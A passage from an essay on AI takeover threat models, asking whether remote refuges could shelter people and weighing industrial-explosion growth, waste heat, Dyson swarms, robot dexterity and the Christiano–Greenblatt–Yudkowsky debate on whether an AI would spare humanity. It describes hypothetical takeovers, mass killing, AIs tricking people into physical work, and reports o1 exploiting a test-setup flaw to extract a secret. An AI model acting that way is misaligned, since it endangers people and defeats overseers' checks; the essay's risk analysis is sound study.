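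That number alone is weak evidence, because the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion that the Dutch army was already losing, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Counting everyone on the Dutch side who died in the campaign raises the share to only about 0.05 percent. But the Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the war, roughly 14 percent of its population, and did not surrender. The share of people an attacker must kill to win control can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred or more, depending on the attacker's strength, the land and what people expect to happen if they surrender.

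Those conditions made surrender unusually likely in the Netherlands. The country is small, flat and crowded, and the German army was already inside it. Many Dutch people could also expect to survive an occupation, whereas people who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have little reason to stop fighting. Even so, the Dutch queen and government escaped to London and continued the war from there. No government could surrender for all of humanity, so an AI that relied on shock would have to defeat or frighten nearly 200 governments.

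Other parts of the history support the Observatory. After the surrender, the occupiers murdered more than 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the country, nearly ninety times as many people as the bombing had killed. Controlling the country made it much easier for them to find and kill people. The occupation ended only because Allied armies came from outside, and if an AI controlled every country, there would be no outside army.

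An AI might also gain control without violence. In AI 2027, humans probably have their last plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, two and a half years before the mass killing. In between, the AI gives officials good advice, cures diseases and pays for a luxurious basic income. A doomsday shelter would do little good during those years because its owner would see no reason to use it.

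### Hill country and the state

Remote country has kept people free from powerful organizations before. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (Scott, 2009) examines the highlands from central Vietnam to northeastern India, which cover 2.5 million square kilometers and are home to about 100 million people from minority groups. Scott argues that over two thousand years, many of their ancestors went there to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labor, epidemics and war in the valley kingdoms.

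The valley kingdoms depended on irrigated rice, which let them gather people and food in one place. Scott calls the difficulty of extending their power uphill the "friction of terrain". A British official complained that in the hills of Burma the paths were narrow and ideal for ambushes, the villages were small and far apart, and malaria killed the troops. The hill peoples added to these difficulties by living in scattered groups, moving often and growing crops that were hard to seize. They stayed free without being isolated, and many traded busily with the valleys.

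Scott says his account makes little sense for the period after 1945. Railroads, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft, helicopters and information technology reduced the friction of terrain so much that the balance of power shifted to governments. Governments wanted secure borders and the hills' natural resources, and they moved in loyal lowland settlers. By his account, the hills had protected people for centuries, but that protection faded within decades once transport and communications improved.

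Reviews in History criticizes Scott for relying almost entirely on secondary sources, nearly all in English, and for underplaying economics. His point about roads and aircraft matters more here, and is less controversial, than his broader claim that hill peoples designed their whole way of life to avoid states. Drones don't catch malaria or need paths, so an AI with enough machines would have even less trouble reaching remote country than a modern army.

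An AI would also have different motives from the old kingdoms, which wanted workers, soldiers and taxes. A group that was expensive to reach and hard to tax was often not worth governing. An AI with its own robots might want none of these things from people, so it would have less reason to rule a remote village. But it might still want the land, or want to make sure nobody there could threaten it. Modern governments moved into the hills for similar reasons.

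The highland peoples mostly survived the loss of their independence. Scott's history also shows why hiding conflicts with rebuilding, even when nobody is trying to exterminate the people in hiding. He argues that many hill communities chose forms of farming and social organization that kept outside states away and prevented states from forming among them. Large permanent fields, stores of grain and central authority would have made them richer and more powerful, but also easier to capture. A hidden group trying to rebuild industry would need to concentrate people and supplies in much the same way.

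The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, come close to being both safe and free. They live without modern technology, attack anyone who approaches, and apparently survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed. Turchin and Green think they might carry on unchanged if the rest of humanity disappeared. But they remain independent because the Indian government forbids visits and chooses to leave them alone. Their bows could not stop it from ending that independence whenever it wanted. An AI might also choose to leave the islanders alone, but they could not force it to.

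### Dangers that end before the supplies do

Refuges are most useful against dangers that the people inside can outlast. The robot mutiny is one example, provided the machines can't make their own fuel and replacements.

Isolation could also protect people from a pandemic that someone engineers with an AI's help. New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza because they enforced effective quarantines. Beckstead thinks it would take a special effort to infect highly isolated people, including the more than 100 peoples who live largely without outside contact. If the AI still depended on human technicians, it might lose its power supply before it could reach them, as in RAND's disease scenario, and a few years in a refuge might then be enough. An AI that could run its own power plants might make that effort, for instance by spraying a pathogen from aircraft, which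 Beckstead says a human attacker could do.

Refuges could also help if society came to rely on AI systems for food deliveries and electricity, and those systems then failed or people shut them down in an emergency. Nobody would be hunting the survivors, who would mainly need food, practical skills and a group that could work together. Beckstead finds refuges most promising in a similar social collapse, though he notes that farmers, hunters and existing survivalist communities would provide much of the same help.

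A refuge might help even during a takeover, if people elsewhere could still win. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the first kind, a submarine or a remote island could keep people and knowledge safe until the fighting ended. For the second, the paper calls for immediate investment in resilience to reduce what an AI could attack. People would have to make that investment before they lost control.

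## Would an AI with no quarrel with people leave remote places alone?

A misaligned AI might have nothing against people and no fear of them, and so no reason to hunt for survivors. Space also offers far more energy and raw material than Earth does. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much light as Earth intercepts. Perhaps such an AI would leave Earth, and people far from its first factories would hardly notice.

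### Why an AI might prefer space

Martin Rees, an astrophysicist and Britain's former Astronomer Royal, has argued for years that intelligent machines would be better off in space. In a 2015 essay for Nautilus, he called Earth's biosphere "far from optimal" for advanced AI. In Scientific American, he wrote that electronic minds would need neither liquid water nor an atmosphere, and might prefer zero gravity for building very large structures. On the website of the SETI League, a group interested in the search for alien civilizations, he adds that such minds need not be aggressive, although Darwinian selection favored aggression along with intelligence. Rees finds the idea that machines might prefer deep space reassuring, because they would then probably leave our descendants undisturbed.

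Rees mostly describes where machine intelligence would end up, often to suggest what astronomers might find around older stars. But an AI would start on Earth, where all its chips, mines and factories are. Mining companies dig in Australia because it is easier to reach than the asteroids, even though the asteroids hold far more metal.

An AI might have uses for Earth, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It could turn the planet's matter into probes bound for other stars and boil off the oceans to cool its computers. Holding back would delay the AI, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of reach.

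Soares also points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI wouldn't have to choose between Earth and space. It could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than it took to collect. He recalls that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is about right for land, but burning everything alive on Earth would release only roughly 2 × 10²² joules, about as much as the planet absorbs from the Sun in two days. An AI's mines, factories and power plants are therefore a more likely threat to people than its need for fuel.

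### Machines that build machines

The speed of an AI's industrial growth would partly determine how much of Earth it used before moving into space. Companies today can buy more machines, but they can't manufacture the workers to run them. If robots could do all the work, including building more robots and the factories that make them, growth would compound. Researchers call this an industrial explosion.

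In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving estimates how fast industry could grow if robots and chips replaced human workers. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, then adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He calculates that the whole system, reproducing itself as fast as possible, could double about once a year, even with the production methods of 2017.

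The main constraint is the industry needed to support the robots, not the robots themselves. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. But it would also need a factory, the factory would need steel and machine tools, and the steelworks would need power. Binder's longer account, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds these costs and delays one at a time. The doubling times below are for factories that run around the clock except during maintenance.

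| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labor, with all output reinvested | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and chips | 0.9 years |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 1.0 years |
| Also delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 years |
| Also some output for people to consume | 2.2 years |

If the machines never stopped and people consumed nothing, the doubling time would be about 9 months. Binder notes that earlier estimates assuming full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), are consistent with a doubling time of about a year.

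These speeds apply to an economy that has already shifted toward construction, metalworking and machinery, and that shift would take years. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, robot production currently doubles about every three years. Suppliers of high-precision reducers, the gears that make a robot's joints strong and accurate, can support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, though that is about 30 times current production.

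Better technology could make growth faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that if useful robots could copy themselves as fast as fruit flies, industry as a whole might double nearly as quickly. It also mentions duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours. But duckweed doesn't make microchips, so its growth shows only that physics allows some complicated things to copy themselves quickly.

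All of these estimates assume that machines can do every necessary job. A note posted with Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), makes the fair criticism that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. An AI with no rivals might also choose to grow slowly. Rivals would add pressure to grow quickly, because if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

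### Nine doublings

Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. The physicist Tom Murphy explains on his blog, Do the Math, that Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so it must warm up to lose more. Nachtrieb and Smith call this the Kelvin Limit and count it among five limits on the growth of AI data centers, in an analysis described on DSHR's Blog (2026).

Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. People use about 20 terawatts, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. Suppose industry grew until its waste heat equaled 10 percent of the absorbed sunlight, or 12,000 terawatts. That is 600 times what people use now, which would take slightly more than nine doublings.

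The power that an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at about 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. To lose 10 percent more heat, it would have to reach

255 × 1.1^(1/4) ≈ 261 kelvins

which is about 6 °C warmer. The ground would probably warm by more than that, because warm air holds more water vapor, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. Spread over the whole planet, 12,000 terawatts is about 24 watts per square meter, roughly six times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists' central estimate is that one such doubling warms the surface by about 3 °C, which would suggest around 18 °C here, although the rule may not hold for so large a change.

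| Doubling time | Time for nine doublings | Basis for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 years | Binder, with machines that never stop |
| 1 year | 9 years | Binder's main estimate |
| 20 months | 15 years | Binder, with half of output reinvested |
| 2 years | 18 years | Binder, roughly, without fossil fuels |
| 3 years | 27 years | Today's growth in robot production |
| 30 years | 270 years | Energy use growing by 2.3 percent a year |

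The last row fits with earlier research. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) cites Mullan and Haqq-Misra's finding that if energy use keeps growing at current rates, direct heating could make Earth much less habitable within hundreds of years. Full automation could shorten that to a decade or two. If all energy use followed Binder's slow start for electricity, the first two doublings would take six years and the next seven would take one year each, for a total of 13 years. The oceans would delay the warming somewhat, but industry could keep growing in the meantime.

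The example assumes that energy use grows as fast as output, that nobody shades the planet to compensate, and, most importantly, that the machines release their heat on Earth. Computers in orbit would radiate their heat into space. The example also assumes that the machines' power comes from nuclear reactors, fuel or energy beamed from space. Solar panels on the ground add far less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway.

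Panels need land, though. At 22 percent efficiency, covering all the land on Earth would supply only about 6,000 terawatts, half the amount in the example, and would leave no room for fields. Remoteness would help for a while, since an AI would presumably cover sunny deserts before cloudy, windswept islands like Kerguelen, but perhaps not for long. If the area covered doubled every year, panels would go from an eighth of the land to all of it in three years.

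Remoteness would give much less protection against waste heat, because winds and ocean currents would spread the warming around the planet. Ten percent is only a round number, and some people might survive that much heat by moving toward the poles, as the RAND team expected in ordinary climate change. After three more doublings, waste heat would equal about 80 percent of the absorbed sunlight. The planet's radiating temperature would be about 40 °C higher than today, even before feedbacks, and people could survive only in artificially cooled shelters. The oceans would take more than a thousand years to boil away, even if all that heat went into them.

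Waste heat also gives an AI a reason to leave Earth, since computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings and space has far more room to get rid of heat. But computers can keep working in places that are too hot to grow wheat. An AI that moved its industry only when its machines began to overheat would probably move it too late to protect people.

### The price of sunlight

Moving industry into space would keep its heat away from Earth, but the industry could also block Earth's sunlight. A Dyson sphere, or Dyson swarm, is a hypothetical shell or cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence that didn't care about people would not leave a gap for Earth, even though it would give up only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output by doing so.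 The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it merely because he can afford to.

A superintelligence would trade sunlight for human work only if it couldn't get more from using the light itself. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the work needed for hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But he objects that this rule assumes that both sides continue to exist, and doesn't guarantee that a worker can earn enough to live on. Many horses, for example, were no longer worth feeding once people had cars.

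To explain why an AI might want a whole star, Yudkowsky argues that companies would not settle for an AI with modest aims. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test setup, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the secret text it was supposed to steal. Yudkowsky thinks that training AI on harder and harder problems produces this kind of persistence.

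The o1 test is good evidence that a model can look for unexpected ways to finish a task, but weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy. The selection argument is stronger, because a hundred easygoing AIs would not protect Earth's sunlight if one ambitious AI built the swarm.

Leaving a gap would also take some engineering. According to the book's supplement, collectors closer to the Sun must orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap would not naturally stay in line with the planet. Infrared radiation from the collectors could also overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. A superintelligence could probably solve both problems if it wanted to.

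Yudkowsky presents this as a reply to one bad argument, that superintelligence must be safe because the solar system is large, and the reply succeeds. People who are more hopeful about survival mostly disagree with him on a separate question, whether an AI would be completely indifferent to people.

### Would an AI pay a very small price?

In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that killing people would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting nature and honoring gods they don't believe in. An AI trained in a world full of people might easily care about them that much. He also thinks the by-products of rapid industry are a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

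Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research takes a similar view. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A rough calculation supports his claim that the AI would lose very little. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away, and each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay shrinks the reachable universe by about one part in 5.5 billion, and a month's delay shrinks it by about one part in 66 billion.

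But there are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so a month's delay would still lose the AI roughly a third of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars. An AI that set aside a billionth of whatever it owned for people could easily accept that loss, but one that simply picked the outcome it valued most would weigh humanity against all those stars, and a slight fondness for people might not outweigh them. Much of the disagreement is about which kind of preferences an advanced AI would have, and nobody knows.

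Greenblatt describes three situations in which a small amount of caring would not save people:

- The AI is impatient, so that even a short delay matters a lot to it.
- Several AIs are racing to expand and can't agree to slow down.
- The AI never gets around to acting on such a minor wish, as often happens with people and organizations.

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If AIs are racing each other and industry doubles every year, one that pauses for a month ends up with about 6 percent less industry than a rival that didn't, and one that pauses for a year ends up with half as much. Either gap could decide a war, even though the delay would lose the AI almost nothing on the scale of the universe.

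Greenblatt guesses there is about a 70 percent chance that an AI which had taken over would care at least slightly about keeping people alive, and that this would be enough to keep them alive. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at about 15 percent. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people, he estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reader who shared many of his intuitions gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little. Yudkowsky and Soares are even more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another part of their supplement, they write that AI will most likely use up the Earth and wipe out humanity in the process.

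Soares accepts that an AI might care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects that it would then make an imitation of humanity that suited its tastes better than existing people do. He adds that even an AI with no interest in people might not ignore them, because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. People guarded this way might survive, but they would not be independent.

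Even an AI that wanted to spare people might not leave them where they were. At about 100 watts each, 8 billion people need only 800 gigawatts, or 4 percent of the energy humanity uses today. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive in shelters while industry destroyed the biosphere would take an AI fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Copying their minds into computers might take even fewer. An AI that cared only slightly about people might therefore move the inhabitants of a remote island into a shelter so that it could use the island.

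## What can human bodies do that machines still cannot?

Binder's growth estimates assume that machines can do every necessary job. Human bodies already do most of these jobs and run on food that grows from the ground.

### Fuel, repair and replacement

An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses an average of 97 watts. Humanoid robots use more, but not enormously more. The table compares a person with two of them: the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and Figure 03, a larger American robot introduced in 2025. The robots' figures come from their makers' specifications.

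| | Adult human | Unitree G1 | Figure 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power | About 100 watts | About 210 watts | About 460 watts |
| Energy carried | About 90 kilowatt-hours in 10 kg of fat | 0.42 kilowatt-hours | 2.3 kilowatt-hours |
| Time before it runs out | Weeks without food, days without water | About 2 hours | About 5 hours |

The person carries more than 200 times as much energy as the G1. This difference matters on a mountainside but hardly at all in a factory, where a robot can recharge whenever it needs to. The Chinese factory robot Walker S2 changes its own battery in about three minutes. With enough spare batteries, it could work most of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a person with a full-time job works about 2,000.

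Bodies also repair themselves. A cut closes in a week or two, and a broken arm usually heals within a few months, though adults cannot regrow a finger or a tooth. A robot can have a new arm within minutes, but only if somebody has a spare and can fit it.

Makers of ordinary industrial arms, which stand in one place and repeat the same movements, often quote tens of thousands of hours between failures. Makers of humanoid robots rarely publish this number. One of the few public records comes from the company Figure, whose older robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They ran for about 1,250 hours over eleven months, and the forearm failed more than any other part. By comparison, a person who works full time for 40 years puts in about 80,000 hours.

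Once a factory exists, robots are much cheaper and quicker to produce than people. The G1 went on sale in 2024 for $16,000, while the US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income family would spend about $234,000 raising a child born in 2015 to the age of 17. But a family with land, seeds and clean water can raise children without a factory, and those children can do the same. A robot factory needs chips, magnets, batteries and precision gears from many suppliers. Better robots will not take this ability away from people, so it will keep helping them survive and stay independent. It gives them no leverage over an AI, because an AI doesn't need people to have children.

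### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could rival adults at checkers and intelligence tests but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. The pattern that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that sight and movement feel easy to people because evolution has refined them in animals over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people still find it hard.

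新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes an October 2026 contest in which four leading AI models controlled simulated robots. The models followed instructions and understood space better than software made specially for robots, but all four lost to a specialized program at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it until the testers told it to hold the handles.

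The paradox describes a pattern and does not set a limit on machines. Evolution took a very long time to produce good hands, but it worked by blind trial and error, and engineers can copy the result. Another explanation for the gap is that people have written down an enormous amount of their reasoning, which AI can learn from, but have recorded almost nothing of what their fingers feel.

### What a video leaves out

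In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks bases a long argument on that missing record. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he also has a commercial interest in the subject.

Some makers of humanoid robots hope that the robots can learn to use their hands by watching people. Tesla workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick up objects, and the company trains its Optimus robot on the videos. The hope is based on earlier work with speech, images and text, where learning from huge amounts of data worked better than rules written by experts.

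Brooks replies that in all those cases, engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech programs cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate it into frequency bands. The methods came from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image programs copy a structure that biologists found in the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time. No comparable technology exists for recording touch, storing it and playing it back.

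A full record of touch would have to capture many signals. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect shape and texture. Others pick up the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, which triggers a tighter grip. Deeper sensors respond to stronger vibrations and to stretching skin, and sensors in the muscles and tendons measure muscle length and force. A video of someone lifting a milk carton shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether the carton is sliding.

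To show how much touch matters, Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see and still feel forces in the rest of her hand, but she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long. The videos show that a person who has always relied on touch needs it, but they are weaker evidence that touch is necessary for a robot that learned without it from the start.

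Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. The usual method teaches a robot which movement to make in response to what its sensors currently detect. People seem to follow a plan, such as "find the edge, then lift", and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

### Doing the job another way

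A reader of the essay mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her movements are very different from other people's and would not be good enough for factory work or nursing. He gave the example of reaching into a bag and finding the right object without looking.

Another reader argued that machines could make up for missing touch with infrared, ultrasound, pressure sensors and other signals. Brooks said he was "not arguing against any of those solutions", only against relying on ordinary cameras. His argument is therefore much less reassuring about AI, because he is criticizing how particular companies train their robots, and a company or an AI could respond by adding sensors. MIT researchers have already attached a robot hand to a person's glove, so that the robot's touch sensors record what happens while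 the person guides its fingers.

Simpler tools can also replace hands. Most robots still grip with suction cups or with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, no one has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. Yet warehouses have automated a lot of work without them, partly because companies changed their packaging to suit suction cups. Brooks expects that in fifteen years, many robots called humanoids will move on wheels and have one to three arms, grippers, and cameras in their hands.

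An AI that designed its own factories could avoid tasks that need delicate fingers, for instance by using plugs that snap together instead of loose wires. But it would have to start with existing power stations and chip plants, which people built for human hands. Cotra and Lee disagree about, among other things, how long the work there will need people. In the meantime, an AI could hire people to do it.

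Some of the obstacles Brooks describes would matter less to a hostile AI than to a company. He warns people to stay three meters away from a full-size walking robot, because a robot twice as tall can put about eight times as much energy into a fall. This danger makes humanoids hard to sell for homes and hospitals, but it wouldn't be an obstacle for an AI that ran a factory with nobody inside, or one that was willing to hurt people.

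### What robots could do in late 2026

On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a robot-control model (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's results for a humanoid with five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in. It tied a trash bag in 44 percent of attempts and closed a ziplock bag in 40 percent. These figures fit Brooks's argument fairly well, since starting a screw thread depends much more on feel than undoing one does.

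*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version on November 10. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives the success rates of an earlier model and the new one on several tasks.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
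| Sweeping trash into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

DeepMind also tried the model on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the robots succeeded 96 percent of the time at picking loose metal brackets out of bins and placing them in the right containers. Apptronik's chief executive said performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real line.

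The trial shows that a humanoid can do one useful job in a real factory, but not that it could replace the worker who normally does that job or do harder work such as repairing a turbine. At one bracket a minute, a 4 percent failure rate would mean about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. If a car needed ten brackets and each pick had an independent 96 percent chance of success, only about two-thirds of the sets would be complete without a correction. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line. The number of attempts matters because 48 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86 to 99 percent.

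*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes.

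This suggests that a model that can write and reason can also work out how to use an unfamiliar body after very little practice. With 100 attempts, the true success rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower than the measured rate. A simulation also leaves out most of what wears robots down, such as dirt, heat and loose screws, and its physics only approximates real contact between a finger and an object.

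Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. A hostile AI would therefore benefit from robot companies' existing controllers, because it wouldn't need to learn balance and grip from scratch.

Robots have recently improved quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot evaluation company Playground, tracks five sets of test tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress during that year but improved sharply afterward. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Three months is also a short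 period from which to predict the next ten years.

Brooks's point about the value of touch has held up better than his forecast that no humanoid with real dexterity will earn a profit before 2035. The forecast could still be right, since the Mercedes trial was only a proof of concept, but it looks less likely than it did in 2025 now that a robot can untie bows seven times out of ten.

### From thousands of robots to millions

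Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies are making. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026. One research firm found 19,100 worldwide and another more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, reports that China shipped more than 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total. The counts may differ partly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. For example, Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) excludes robots on wheels from its count of Unitree's total production up to August.

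Doubling the lowest and highest of these half-year counts gives roughly 38,000 to 80,000 robots a year. To see how far that is from mass production, suppose that the goal is 100 million a year, slightly more than the number of cars and trucks the world makes. The number of doublings needed from a starting rate of 10,000 a year is

log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 13.3

Production has already passed that starting point, so two or three of those doublings are done.

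| Starting rate | Doublings needed | At 6 months each | At 1 year each | At 3 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a year | 13.3 | 7 years | 13 years | 40 years |
| 38,000 a year | 11.4 | 6 years | 11 years | 34 years |
| 80,000 a year | 10.3 | 5 years | 10 years | 31 years |

The three-year column uses Epoch AI's figure for recent growth in robot production, but humanoid production is growing faster. One of the research firms found that humanoid shipments had risen by nearly 300 percent in a year, which is almost two doublings. Few industries keep up that pace once they are large. Epoch AI estimates that gear suppliers could now support 500,000 humanoids a year, so production can double only about three or four more times before those suppliers have to expand. Production would have to double seven or eight times in two years to reach AI 2027's million robots a month by the end of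 2028.

Raw material is a smaller obstacle. If each robot weighed 60 kilograms, 100 million robots would weigh 6 million tonnes, less than a twentieth of the weight of the cars and trucks made each year. About 130 million babies are born each year, so making 100 million robots a year would add robots nearly as fast as people are born, and the robots could start work at once.

Shipping a robot doesn't mean it can do a useful job. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for humanoid robot shipments in China in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000. But Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that production has outrun proven demand, and that the industry must now show its robots can work reliably and cheaply. Better software could still make today's clumsy robots more useful,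 within the limits of their motors and sensors.

### Generations and months

Evolution adapted human bodies to Earth, so people can live off the land in places where a robot would need a supply line. But evolution is slow. The ability to digest milk as an adult took thousands of years to become common, even though it gave some early farmers and herders a strong advantage. By contrast, Gemini Robotics 2.5 appeared 103 days after Gemini Robotics 2, and about a hundred such intervals fit into a 28-year human generation. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the July model could adapt to a new robot body in a few hours.

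That comparison favors machines too much in one respect, because it sets new software against human genes. Robot hardware changes more slowly than software, and the two-fingered gripper has stayed in use for 60 years. People can also adapt without genetic change. They settled the Arctic with fur clothing, boats and hunting skills, and they can redesign their tools as quickly as anyone redesigns a robot. But they can't quickly redesign the body itself, which needs oxygen, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures.

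Humans' adaptation to Earth also helps them only while Earth stays much as it is. When air is so hot and humid that a wet thermometer reads 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade will eventually die, because sweat can no longer cool the body. If an AI's industry heated the planet that much, engineers could give its robots larger radiators or more heat-resistant parts, but human bodies could not adapt in time.

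## Does an AI need a body of its own to act in the world?

An AI without a robot could still get people to do physical work for it by paying, persuading or tricking them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, argued in 2022 that this would be enough to make AI dangerous. His Cold Takes blog post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, is probably the best-known reply to the idea that AI is harmless because it has no body.

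### People on another planet

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down human civilization and can act only through the internet. He thinks they would be a serious threat, and that a large population of AIs would be too, for the same reasons. The argument only requires each AI to do what a capable person could do working remotely from a computer, so it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

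He estimates the size of the population from the cost of training. Suppose that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that went into training could then run the AI for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year each. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and 30,000 times the number of agents that OpenAI reported running at once in September 2026. Both inputs are guesses about an AI of the 2030s, so the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

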